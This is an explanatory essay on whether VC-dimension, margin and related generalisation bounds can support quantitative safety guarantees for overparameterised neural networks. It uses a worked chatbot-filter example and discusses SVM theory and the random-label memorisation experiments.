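# Can VC-dimension and margin bounds support a safety guarantee for overparameterised models?

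## What does a generalisation bound promise, and what would a safety guarantee need?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule fitted to past examples will do on new ones. Its central results are generalisation bounds, theorems that use a model's error rate on its training data to set an upper limit on its error rate on new data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the foundations around 1970. In the 1990s the theory gave reasons to trust the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two kinds of input by as wide a gap as possible. Those reasons relied on VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is, and on margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples.

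Many neural networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than training examples, usually enough to fit the training data perfectly. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) compares well-known entrants to the ImageNet image-recognition contest, which supplied 1.2 million training images. All had more parameters than training images, and the largest had about a thousand times as many.

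A safety guarantee is a justified statement that a specified harmful behaviour will not occur, or will occur at most at a stated rate, under stated conditions of use. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a rigorous theory of how deep networks generalise might let testers extrapolate from a limited set of trials to a wider range of conditions. How far such a theory could support a guarantee depends on what a generalisation bound establishes, and the simplest bounds are enough to show this.

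Suppose a company that runs a chatbot wants a filter to flag dangerous messages, such as requests for help with building a weapon. It collects 50,000 past messages, and reviewers label each one dangerous or harmless to create the training data. A training algorithm then picks a filter that does well on these data from a class of candidates. Learning theorists score how well a filter does using a loss. The usual choice for classifiers is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the chosen filter gets 500 of the 50,000 messages wrong, its average loss on the training data is 1%.

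The company already has labels for those messages, so that figure is of little use in itself. The company wants to know the risk, which is the expected loss on a fresh message. Under 0–1 loss, this is the probability that the filter misclassifies the next message. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because it depends on the unknown distribution from which messages come. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on the generalisation gap, which is the risk minus the average loss on the training data.

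Every bound in this section assumes that training messages and future messages are drawn independently from the same distribution (the "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., assumption). Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, points out two ways this can fail. The training examples may depend on one another, as they would if a few hundred users had pasted the same text thousands of times, and 50,000 messages would then carry less information than 50,000 independent ones. The new inputs may also come from a different distribution. Petersen and Zech concede that in practice it is often unclear whether independence holds, and that it typically does not.

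### One model, fixed in advance

Suppose the company bought its filter from a supplier, and the 50,000 messages played no part in making or choosing it. Each message is then like one toss of a biased coin, where "heads" is a mistake and the bias is the risk. The question becomes how far the share of heads in n tosses can stray from the bias. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, gives the answer: the chance that the observed error rate falls short of the risk by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Set that chance equal to a small number δ, solve for ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ

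risk ≤ observed error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.0068, or about 0.7 percentage points. A filter that makes 500 mistakes has a risk of at most 1.7%.

This is the basic test-set bound. Its allowance depends only on the number of fresh examples, not on the filter's internals, so a network with a trillion parameters gets the same allowance as a rule with two. Halving the allowance takes four times as many examples.

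### The price of choosing

A filter that the company trained itself is different, because the training algorithm chose it for doing well on those same messages. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition by asking each candidate for a single shot. Each poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye, but with enough of them, one probably will and will be picked.

Under Hoeffding's inequality, each filter has up to a 1% chance of appearing more than 0.7 percentage points better than it is. Among a million candidates, up to 10,000 on average could look that much better than they are, and an algorithm that minimises training error tends to select from those. The one-model formula does not apply to the selected filter, because the theorem does not cover a classifier fitted and scored on the same sample. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) therefore uses the formula in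 its simulations only as a diagnostic for comparison.

The repair is to ask for more than one needs. Instead of bounding the gap for the winner, whose identity depends on the data, one bounds it for every member of the class at once, so that the bound holds for whichever one training picks. This is uniform convergence. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances (the "union bound"), so for a class H with |H| members the chance that any of them has a gap of ε or more is at most |H| × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving as before gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model in H,

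gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With a million filters, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. To keep the total chance of failure at one in a hundred, each filter's chance of failure can be at most one in a hundred million. Hoeffding's tail falls so steeply that the allowance is still only double, exactly, what it is for a single filter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats ln|H| as the length of the message needed to specify one member of the class, and a short description that fits many examples is unlikely to be a fluke.

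The bound is tighter for a filter that makes no training mistakes, which is the usual case for overparameterised models, because it only has to rule out that a bad filter classified the whole sample correctly by luck. A filter with risk above ε makes no mistakes on n messages with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−nε). Summing over the class as before gives a risk of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n. This still depends on ln|H|, but in the example it is about 0.04%, far below 1.4 points.

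That dependence does little harm while the class is small compared with e^n, but makes the bound useless once the class is larger. Seldin gives an example in which a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or an even day. There are 2n students, the learner sees a sample of n, and the class contains all 2^(2n) possible assignments of odd and even to IDs. Some assignment fits the sample perfectly, but it can do no better than guess on students outside the sample. They make up at least half of the total, so its expected risk is at least 25%. The finite-class bound allows a gap of 83 percentage points here, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

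The same reasoning applies to test data. If the company keeps back 50,000 fresh messages, tests one finished filter on them and stops, the one-model bound applies. If it tests twenty filters and ships the best, it has selected from a class of twenty, and the allowance rises from 0.7 to 0.9 points. This small increase is enough only if the company drew up all twenty filters before testing any of them. If engineers use the results to design the next filter, they need either fresh data or an allowance that accounts for every filter they might have tried. Seldin adds that research groups competing on a public dataset collectively make this kind of selection without anyone counting the models tried, and he considers many popular datasets heavily overfitted for that reason.

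### What the 99% refers to

The probability 1 − δ ranges over draws of the training set. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) describes δ as the chance that the bound fails because of an "unusual" training set. Suppose a hundred companies each collect their own 50,000 messages from the same stream, train a filter and apply the formula with δ = 0.01. On average, at most one of them will get a false bound, and that company can't tell from its own data that its bound is false.

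The risk is the filter's error rate on future messages. The company's full statement therefore contains two probabilities: the filter gets at most 2.4% of future messages wrong (1% observed plus 1.4 percentage points), and the procedure that produced that figure fails for at most one training set in a hundred. The 99% is not the share of messages that the filter handles correctly. Strictly, it isn't the probability that the bound holds for this particular filter either, because once the data are in, the filter's risk is a fixed number and the bound is either true or false.

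The distinction matters in practice because a much higher confidence level requires only a slightly larger allowance. If the company lowers δ from one in a hundred to one in a million, the allowance for its million filters grows from 1.4 to 1.7 points. It can then advertise 99.9999% confidence, even though the filter makes as many mistakes as before.

### Four tests for a bound

Dalrymple and colleagues define a quantitative safety guarantee by three components: a specification of which effects are acceptable, a model of the world in which the system acts, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification relative to that model. The certificate may be a proof that covers all inputs or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. A generalisation bound appears to fit this definition, with the loss as the specification, the i.i.d. assumption as the world model,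 and the theorem as the verifier. There are therefore four questions to ask of any bound: whether the loss is an adequate specification, whether the i.i.d. assumption is an adequate world model, whether the theorem is an adequate verifier, and whether the bound is small enough.

*Is the bound small enough?* At a risk of 2.4%, a filter that reads a million messages a day may get 24,000 of them wrong. Some bounds are much worse. A vacuous bound is no better than what is known without data. Valle-Pérez and Louis apply the word to any bound above 100% error, but a bound of 50% is equally uninformative if tossing a coin would do as well. Bounds based on counting models become vacuous even for small networks. A computer that stores each parameter in 32 bits can represent at most 2^(32p) networks with p parameters, so ln|H| is about 22p, and with 50,000 examples the finite-class allowance exceeds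 100 percentage points at roughly 4,500 parameters. A vacuous bound is not evidence that the network is bad, because its true risk may still be tiny. Safety engineers have a much stricter standard in mind. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), quantitative risk bounds could provide assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, though current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

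A bound on the 0–1 loss may not limit harm, because that loss counts a false alarm and a missed weapon request equally. If 1% of messages are dangerous, a filter that never flags anything has a risk of 1%, so a bound of 2.4% does not rule out a filter that misses every dangerous message. The company could apply the bound to the dangerous messages alone, but it has only about 500 of them, and the allowance for a million filters would then be 13.6 points. It could instead give worse mistakes a larger loss. Seldin uses the example of a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to such a loss, but the allowance grows in proportion to the range of the loss. With 50,000 examples and a single fixed alarm, the allowance is about 20,000 kroner per prediction, ten times the cost of the call-out.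 Varshney (2016) adds in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that the harm to people can depend on the input as well as on the answer, so the same mistake can do serious harm in one case and none in another.

*Does the distribution match the use?* Distribution shift, a difference between the distributions of training inputs and inputs in use, violates the assumptions of a generalisation bound. Gaps in the training data don't weaken a bound if the missing inputs are also rare in use. Petersen and Zech give the example of a coffee drinker who never buys coffee for less than a euro. The drinker's data contain nothing about cheap coffee, but the risk of misjudging it is low because the drinker will hardly ever buy any. This doesn't hold for a filter against dangerous requests, because people who want to get past it will look for wording that its training data lacked. Deployment can also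 change the inputs. Seldin mentions a model that predicts congestion on a network link and stops being valid once operators reroute traffic based on its predictions. For a system such as a self-driving car, nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs, so any measured failure rate, according to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), only approximates the rate in operation.

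A generalisation bound limits a model's risk, which is its average error, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular output is correct. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) describe a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that doesn't guarantee that this answer is right. Their paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, contrasts such average-case statements with worst-case ones, which hold for every input. Varshney argues similarly that if a diagnostic model will be used on only a handful of patients, its largest error matters more than its average error, and the error rate among those patients may be well above the risk. The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A filter with a risk of 1% may fail on a random scatter of messages or every time on one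 phrasing that anyone can copy, and the bound is the same in both cases.

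## How do VC dimension and margin justify trusting a support vector machine?

The finite-class bound fits even the simplest common filter poorly. Suppose the company scores each message on 20 features, such as its length and the number of chemicals it names. The filter multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. This is a linear classifier. Its weights can be any real numbers, so the class is infinite and so is ln|H|. A computer rounds the weights, which makes the class finite, but then the bound depends on the rounding. With 10,000 training messages and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 15 percentage points with 32-bit numbers and 22 points with 64-bit numbers, although the two filters would behave almost identically.

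### Counting labellings instead of filters

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) got round this in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* by counting the different ways a class of filters can label a sample. Two filters that give the same label to every message in a sample make the same mistakes on it, so they count as one for that sample. The growth function of a class is the largest number of different labellings its members can produce on r inputs. A threshold on a single feature can cut a sorted row of r messages in only r + 1 places, so its growth function is r + 1. No growth function can exceed 2^r, the number of ways to label r inputs as dangerous or harmless.

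A class shatters a set of r inputs if it can produce all 2^r labellings of them. The VC dimension, D, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. The class need not shatter every set of that size.

A straight line can produce all eight labellings of three points in the plane that don't lie in a row. It can separate any one point from the other two or leave all three on one side, and either side can be the "dangerous" one. No set of four points allows every labelling. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line can give it one label and the other three the opposite label. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, because the diagonals cross. Lines in the plane therefore have VC dimension D = 3.

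With d features instead of two, the VC dimension is d + 1. The origin and the point at distance 1 along each axis form a set of d + 1 points that can be shattered. Each axis gets a weight of +1 or −1 to match the label wanted for its point, and the added constant is +½ or −½ to match the origin's. The constant is too small to overturn any other label, so every labelling is possible. No set of d + 2 points can be shattered. Radon's theorem (1921) states that any such set can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls (the regions the points span) overlap, as the diagonals did, so no flat boundary can separate the groups.

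The company's filter has 20 features, so D = 21. Training also adjusts 21 numbers, counting the threshold, but a class's VC dimension does not always equal its number of adjustable numbers. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) describes a class with one adjustable number, α, that labels an input x by the sign of sin(αx). However many of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on we choose, and however we label them, some α reproduces those labels, so the class has infinite VC dimension.

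### From labellings to a bound

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a growth function either equals 2^r for every r or stays below a polynomial in r. A sharper form, which textbooks call Sauer's lemma, limits the number of labellings to (er/D)^D once r reaches D. For the company's filter and 20,000 messages, this allows at most about 10^72 of the 10^6,020 possible labellings.

The count has to cover 20,000 messages, although the company has only 10,000, because the bound is about messages outside the training data. The proof imagines a second sample of the same size. Vapnik and Chervonenkis show that if some filter's training error is far from its risk and the samples are large enough, its error rates on the two samples will differ by at least half that gap with probability at least one half. This replaces a question about an unknown distribution with one about 2n messages. The messages all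 come independently from the same distribution, so every way of splitting them into two halves is equally likely. For any one labelling, a random split seldom puts most of the mistakes in the same half. The union bound adds up that small chance over all the labellings, so the growth function at 2n replaces |H|.

Burges quotes a version with better constants from a 1995 book by Vapnik. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every classifier in the class,

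gap ≤ √( (D(ln(2n/D) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

For D = 21, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the allowance is √(171/10,000), or 0.13, so a filter that gets 1% of its training messages wrong has a risk of at most 14%. The constants in the 1971 paper give an allowance of 37 percentage points instead of 13. A test-set bound from 10,000 fresh messages has an allowance of 1.5 percentage points.

So the bound is informative here, and it holds for any distribution of messages. But it loosens quickly as the number of features grows. A linear classifier for images of 28 by 28 pixels has D = 785, and with 10,000 training images the allowance is 58 percentage points, which is more than the 50% error rate of a coin toss. Burges also objects to calling the right-hand side of the bound the "guaranteed risk", as some earlier authors did, because the bound holds only with a certain probability.

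### The support vector machine

When a flat boundary can separate the training data, usually many can. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) gave a method for finding the one with the largest margin γ, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The classifier predicts the sign of the score w·x + b, where w holds the weights, x the features and b a constant. If w and b are scaled so that the nearest examples score +1 or −1, their distance from the boundary is 1/‖w‖. Training therefore looks for the smallest ‖w‖ for which every positive example scores at least +1 and every negative example at most −1. The examples nearest the boundary are the support vectors. They alone determine it, so deleting any other example doesn't change it.

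Most real data are not separable. Cortes and Vapnik extended the method to such data in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995). Their "soft-margin" version lets an example fall short of the required score but adds a penalty proportional to the shortfall. The user decides how heavily the penalty weighs against a wider margin.

A flat boundary can also be too simple. A message that names a chemical or mentions a crowded station may be harmless, but one that does both is worrying. One remedy is to add products of features as new features, so that a flat boundary in the larger space is curved in the original space. But the number of products grows rapidly. With just four pixel values per product, a 16 by 16 pixel image has 183 million of these features.

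The support vector machine never has to compute the features of the larger space. Training and prediction use the examples only through inner products, and a kernel is a function that gives the inner product in the larger space directly from the original features, a shortcut called the "kernel trick". For products of four pixels, the kernel is (x·z)^4, which takes 256 multiplications, a sum and a fourth power. The popular Gaussian kernel, e^(−‖x−z‖²/2σ²), corresponds to a space with infinitely many features. If the width σ is small, each training example affects only its immediate surroundings, and the machine can fit any labels to any number of distinct points.

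Its VC dimension is then infinite. Uniform convergence fails for such a class, so the plain VC bound does not apply. Yet these machines often did very well on test data, which Burges calls "a striking conundrum". Evidently, a method with infinite VC dimension can still perform well. Another example is the rule that copies the label of the nearest training example.

### Margin in place of dimension

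Vapnik argued that a wide margin removes most of that flexibility. Suppose all inputs lie within distance R of the origin, and count only the labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can produce while staying at least γ from every point. Such boundaries can shatter at most (R/γ)² points, however many features there are.

Suppose hyperplanes through the origin can shatter k points x₁, …, x_k, each of length at most R, with margin γ. Then for every choice of labels yᵢ = ±1 there is a w of length 1 with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ for every i. Adding these k inequalities gives kγ ≤ w·(Σyᵢxᵢ), which is at most the length of Σyᵢxᵢ. If we choose each label by an independent fair coin toss, the cross terms in the squared length of this sum average to zero, so its mean is Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most kR². At least one labelling therefore gives a sum no longer than R√k. For that labelling kγ ≤ R√k, so k ≤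 (R/γ)².

Burges restates a theorem of Vapnik's in which the VC dimension is at most (R/γ)², rounded up, plus one, or d + 1 if that is smaller. If the messages lie within a distance of 1 from the centre and the margin is 0.224, (R/γ)² rounds up to 20 and the dimension is at most 21. The allowance for 10,000 messages is then 13 points, the same as for the 20-feature filter, even though the machine now uses infinitely many features. Halving the margin would raise the limit on the dimension to 81 and the allowance to 23 points.

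Burges's theorem is about what he calls "gap tolerant classifiers", so that calculation isn't yet a bound for a support vector machine. Gap tolerant classifiers give no answer for an input that falls in the strip along the boundary or outside the ball of radius R, and those inputs never count as errors. A real filter has to label a new message even when it falls close to the boundary, where we would expect the filter to be wrong.

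### A margin read off the data

The original argument also fails to fix the class before the data arrive, as the VC bound requires. The margin is known only after training, so a company that finds a margin of 0.224 and then applies the bound for "boundaries with a margin of at least 0.224" has used the data to choose the class. This is the same problem as in the archers example, with classes instead of filters.

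John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett and two colleagues used the fat-shattering dimension to repair the argument in 1998, in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, and Bartlett applied it to neural networks that year. Ordinary shattering requires only that scores fall on the correct side of zero. A class fat-shatters a set of inputs at scale γ if each input can be given a reference level such that, for every labelling, some member of the class scores at least γ above the level on the inputs labelled +1 and at least γ below it on the rest. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set the class can fat-shatter at that scale. For linear scores with ‖w‖ at most 1, it is no more than (R/γ)², by nearly the same coin-tossing argument.

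The proof uses the slack that a margin provides. If every training example clears the boundary by γ, rounding the scores to within about γ/2 leaves the labels correct. After rounding, only finitely many patterns of scores remain on 2n inputs, and the fat-shattering dimension limits how many. The union bound then applies as before. Because the margin is found from the data, the proof covers a list of possible margins and divides δ among them.

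A simpler derivation, which Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson published in 2002, gives numbers for an actual support vector machine. In its usual textbook form, for a boundary through the origin and a margin γ fixed in advance, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

risk ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2R/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

In the example, the last two terms come to about 10 points, but that assumes a margin fixed in advance, and the company read its margin off the data. To allow for this, it can list R/2, R/4, R/8 and so on before training, and give the first entry half of δ, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. It then has to round its observed margin of 0.224 R down to R/8, which raises the allowance to 18 points, but the bound covers every new message within the ball, including those near the boundary. The first term accounts for data that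 aren't separable. If 2% of the training messages lie closer than R/8 to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, the bound rises by 2 points.

### Counting support vectors

Another argument does not use the margin. It considers what happens when one of the n training examples is removed and the machine is retrained, then tested on that example. If the example was not a support vector, the boundary does not move, so a machine that had separated the data still classifies the example correctly. Only support vectors can therefore become errors, and repeating the test for every example shows that the expected risk of a machine trained on n − 1 examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by n. Cortes and Vapnik report that this ratio can be as low as 0.03 on real problems, with good results in a feature space of a billion dimensions.

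A ratio of 0.03 suggests a risk of at most 3%, but this is an average over training sets and gives no assurance about the one the company drew. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) presents a version that holds with probability 1 − δ. It treats the examples that are not support vectors as a test set, and loosens the bound to account for training having chosen which examples those were. There are C(10,000, 300) ways to choose 300 support vectors from 10,000 messages, and the logarithm of that number is about 1,344. With no errors on the other 9,700 messages, the bound on the risk is 14%.

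The number of support vectors is also a poor guide for comparing machines. Burges found many cases in which the error rose as this number fell, and he says he never found a use for the bound.

### Tight theory, loose numbers

In one sense the margin theory is now almost complete. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, proved that if every training example has a margin of at least γ, the risk is at most a constant times

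( (R/γ)² ln n + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

The proof reduces the problem to the finite-class bound. It projects the feature space at random into k dimensions and rounds each boundary to a point on a grid. With rare exceptions, neither step changes an example's score by much compared with γ, so the rounded boundary gives nearly the same labels. The grid has about e^(ck) points for some constant c, so ln|H| is proportional to k. A wider margin allows a coarser grid and fewer dimensions, and k of the order of (R/γ)² ln n is enough.

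They also proved a lower bound. For almost any margin and sample size, there is a distribution on which some boundary achieves that margin on the training data but still has a risk as high as the formula gives, up to a constant. A small gap remained between the upper and lower bounds when some training examples fall inside the margin. Larsen and Schalburg (2025) closed this gap in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*. They concede that the improvement may seem small, but it establishes the rate for a classic model.

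"Tight" here means that no bound using only the sample size, the margin, the radius and the share of examples inside the margin can be much better. The lower bound that shows this is about the worst distribution, which may not resemble anyone's messages. Anyone who wants a smaller bound for their own data has to use some further fact about that data. Neither paper specifies the constants in its bounds, so the company cannot turn them into a percentage.

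Burges trained machines with Gaussian kernels of various widths on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 60,000 more. He put (R/γ)² into the VC formula, although the step from gap tolerant classifiers to support vector machines isn't rigorous. The resulting bounds were about a hundred times the measured error, at tens of per cent for machines that got fewer than 1% of the test images wrong. The bound could still help in choosing a kernel width, because it was lowest at almost the same width as the test error. For the digits 2 to 9, the value of σ² that minimised the bound was within a factor of two of the best one. The support-vector bound was tighter, but it had no minimum over the widths tested, so it didn't help in choosing a width.

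Langford got better numbers with a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers a random choice among models. Here the boundary is drawn at random from a distribution centred on the direction of the trained machine's weights, so strictly speaking the bound applies to this randomised classifier and not to the machine itself. Langford computed it for eight public datasets of 145 to 1,428 examples and compared it with a test-set bound from the 30% of examples held out of training. The PAC-Bayes bound was informative, in contrast to what Langford calls "a tradition of quantitatively impractical margin bounds", but the test-set bound was better, even when the PAC-Bayes bound used all the data. For the smallest dataset, about 44 held-out examples gave a better bound than a margin theorem applied to all 145. The bound from counting support vectors did not work well either.

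Both tutorials suggest that people trusted support vector machines mainly because of held-out data. The evidence Burges lists for their accuracy consists of test-set error rates that matched or beat those of competing methods. He describes the theoretical arguments as plausibility arguments, and writes that no theory guaranteed high accuracy for a given family of these machines on a given problem. The bounds had more influence on design, where they gave a reason to maximise the margin and sometimes a way to choose a setting such as the kernel width.

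Langford argues that training-set bounds are still worth working on because holding out examples leaves fewer for training. With some learning methods and problems, adding the test examples to the training data can reduce the risk from 50% to zero. However, Langford recommends the test-set bound for reporting how well a classifier performs, and criticises the common habit of reporting the held-out error rate plus or minus two standard deviations. If a classifier makes no mistakes on the test data, that method gives a zero-width interval around zero, however few examples there were. With n test examples and confidence 1 − δ, the test-set bound instead limits the risk to ln(1/δ)/n, so a classifier that makes no mistakes on a thousand fresh messages has a risk of at most 0.46%, with 99% confidence.

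## What does VC dimension say about a network with more parameters than examples?

The company's linear filter had a VC dimension of 21 and 10,000 training messages, so the bound was loose but usable. To apply the same bound to a neural network, we need its VC dimension, which is harder to find.

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The architecture fixes the number of units and their connections, and training sets the parameters, which are the weights and constants. An architecture therefore defines a class of classifiers, with one member for each setting of the parameters.

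### How depth enters

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, worked out almost exactly how large the dimension of such a class can be. For ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, there are constants c and C such that

c · WL log(W/L) ≤ largest VC dimension ≤ C · WL log W.

In practice, a network's depth L is tiny compared with its number of parameters W, so the upper and lower bounds on VC dimension differ only by a constant factor. A deep network can have many units of VC dimension per parameter, whereas a linear classifier has one.

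The upper bound comes from counting the labellings a network can give a fixed set of inputs as its parameters vary. For each input, every ReLU is either on (its weighted sum is positive) or off. As long as none of them switches, the network's output is a polynomial in the parameters, and a classical theorem limits how many combinations of signs a set of polynomials can take. The proof must also count the ways the units can switch. A weight in the first layer affects the units in that layer and every later one, so it enters the count once per layer, which produces the factor L. The factor is close to 1 if most of the parameters are near the output. It also disappears if the units can output only 0 or 1, because an early weight then affects later layers only through a pattern of zeros and ones.

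Bartlett and colleagues proved the lower bound by building networks that store labels in the binary digits of their weights. Each input names one weight and one digit. The first layer picks out the weight, and the later layers read its digits a few at a time, so a deeper network can store more labels in each weight. Training is unlikely to produce such a network. The theorem also guarantees a dimension this high only for some architecture of each size, not for every one.

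### Examples per unit of dimension

In the VC formula that Burges quotes, the allowance depends almost entirely on n/D, the number of training examples per unit of VC dimension. With one example per unit, the allowance is 130 percentage points. It falls below 100 points at about 2.7 examples per unit and below 50 at about 18. Reducing it to 10 points takes roughly 840 examples per unit, and reducing it to one point takes about 135,000.

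In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of Inception, an image-classification network, with 1,649,402 parameters. They used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The VC formula is for two classes, so suppose the task is to tell animals from vehicles. If the dimension equals the number of parameters, an allowance of 10 points would require about 1.4 billion images, 28,000 times as many as the network was trained on. With 50,000 images the allowance is 118 points. This is the maximum, because the proof relies on counting the possible labellings of 100,000 images, and there are only 2^100,000.

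The true VC dimension may be higher or lower than the number of parameters. The simplest network in the same paper has 1.2 million parameters and a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 512 units. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem gives an explicit upper limit of about 38 million for the VC dimension of a two-class version of this network.

Large language models seem to be in a better position because they have much more training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters, trained on 17.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its main training stage. If every token is an independent example and the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, there are 219 examples per unit of dimension, and the allowance on the rate of wrong guesses at the next token is 18 percentage points.

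Both assumptions are too generous. The model is a Transformer, a kind of network that uses attention to combine information from different positions in a text. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proved that the VC dimension of a Transformer with W parameters, L layers and inputs of T tokens is at most of order WL log(TW), and that some Transformers nearly reach this limit. Multiplying the 80 billion parameters by the 48 layers, while ignoring the logarithm and the constants, already raises the allowance to 84 points. Including the logarithm makes the bound vacuous. The theorem covers only "hard" attention, in which each position draws only on the highest-scoring positions. Yang and colleagues expect worse scaling for softmax attention, the usual kind.

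The tokens of one passage are also not independent. The model was trained on windows of 8,192 tokens, so 17.5 trillion tokens make about 2.1 billion windows. If each window is one example, the model has 37 parameters per example. Even a small model can be overparameterised in this sense. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 1.08 billion parameters and 5.03 trillion training tokens, or almost 4,700 tokens per parameter, but those tokens fill only about 610 million windows.

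### The random-label experiment

One could object that the VC dimension is defined over every setting of the parameters, while training may reach only a small, well-behaved part of the class. If so, the relevant dimension is that of the reachable part, which might be low enough for a useful bound.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the same networks twice on CIFAR10 images, first with the true labels and then with labels drawn at random from the ten classes. The random labels had no relation to the images. The architecture, training algorithm and settings stayed the same. Every network in the table reached zero training error on the true labels, and the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly too. Training on random labels took only slightly longer, although the researchers had expected it to stall or slow down sharply.

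| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0.0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

The networks trained on random labels did no better than chance on new images, since guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%. The number of parameters also predicts the results on true labels poorly. The network with three hidden layers has slightly more parameters than small Inception, but its generalisation gap is more than three times as large.

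The networks also fitted images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the training error stayed at zero for every proportion they tried, while the test error rose steadily towards 90%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network got 95.2% of its random training labels right, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

These runs used no regularisers, which are additions to training meant to discourage overfitting. Zhang and colleagues also tried three regularisers: data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images; weight decay, which penalises large weights; and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They helped, but not enough to explain the small gap on true labels. Random cropping, a form of augmentation, lowered small Inception's test error from 14.3% to 10.7%, and weight decay alone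 lowered it to 14.0%. Without regularisers, the ImageNet network had a test error of 40%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. Using all three lowered it to 22%. Regularisers also mostly failed to prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels. The one exception was the small AlexNet, which didn't converge on random labels under weight decay.

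Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can memorise any labels for any n distinct inputs with d features. For 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, that is 102,352 weights, a sixteenth as many as small Inception has. The first layer projects the images onto a line so that each has its own position. Each image has a unit that switches on just before its position and stays on from there. The first unit's output weight sets the first image's score. The second unit is off for the first image, so its output weight can correct the second image's score without changing the first's, and so on along the line.

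### Why a bound needs more than the architecture

Suppose someone proposes a formula that limits the generalisation gap for every distribution, using only the architecture and the number of examples. It has to cover the randomly labelled images, on which small Inception's gap was 90 points, so it must give a limit of at least 90 points. The true-label run has the same architecture and the same number of examples. It therefore gets the same limit, although its gap was only 14 points. Adding the training algorithm or its step size to the formula wouldn't help, because these were also the same in both runs. (A bound may fail for a few unlucky training sets, but bad luck can't explain why this happened with every network.)

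The experiment also answers the objection about the part of the class that training can reach. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that if this part were simple, random labels would have produced a high training error. We can quantify this by merging the ten classes into two groups of five. By the exact form of Sauer's lemma, a class with a VC dimension below 24,500 can produce fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible two-group labellings of 50,000 images. Such a class would almost never be able to match random labels, yet small Inception matched them all. So the VC dimension is almost certainly at least 24,500, even counting only the networks that training can reach. At that dimension the allowance is already 109 points.

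This argument does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or the trained weights, such as margin bounds, because the labels and weights differed between the two runs.

### Two claims that are often confused

A vacuous VC bound, such as an error rate of at most 118%, holds for every classifier, good or bad, so it does not imply that the network will fail on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a finite VC dimension is necessary for a guarantee that holds under every distribution, but that a learner can do well without such a guarantee.

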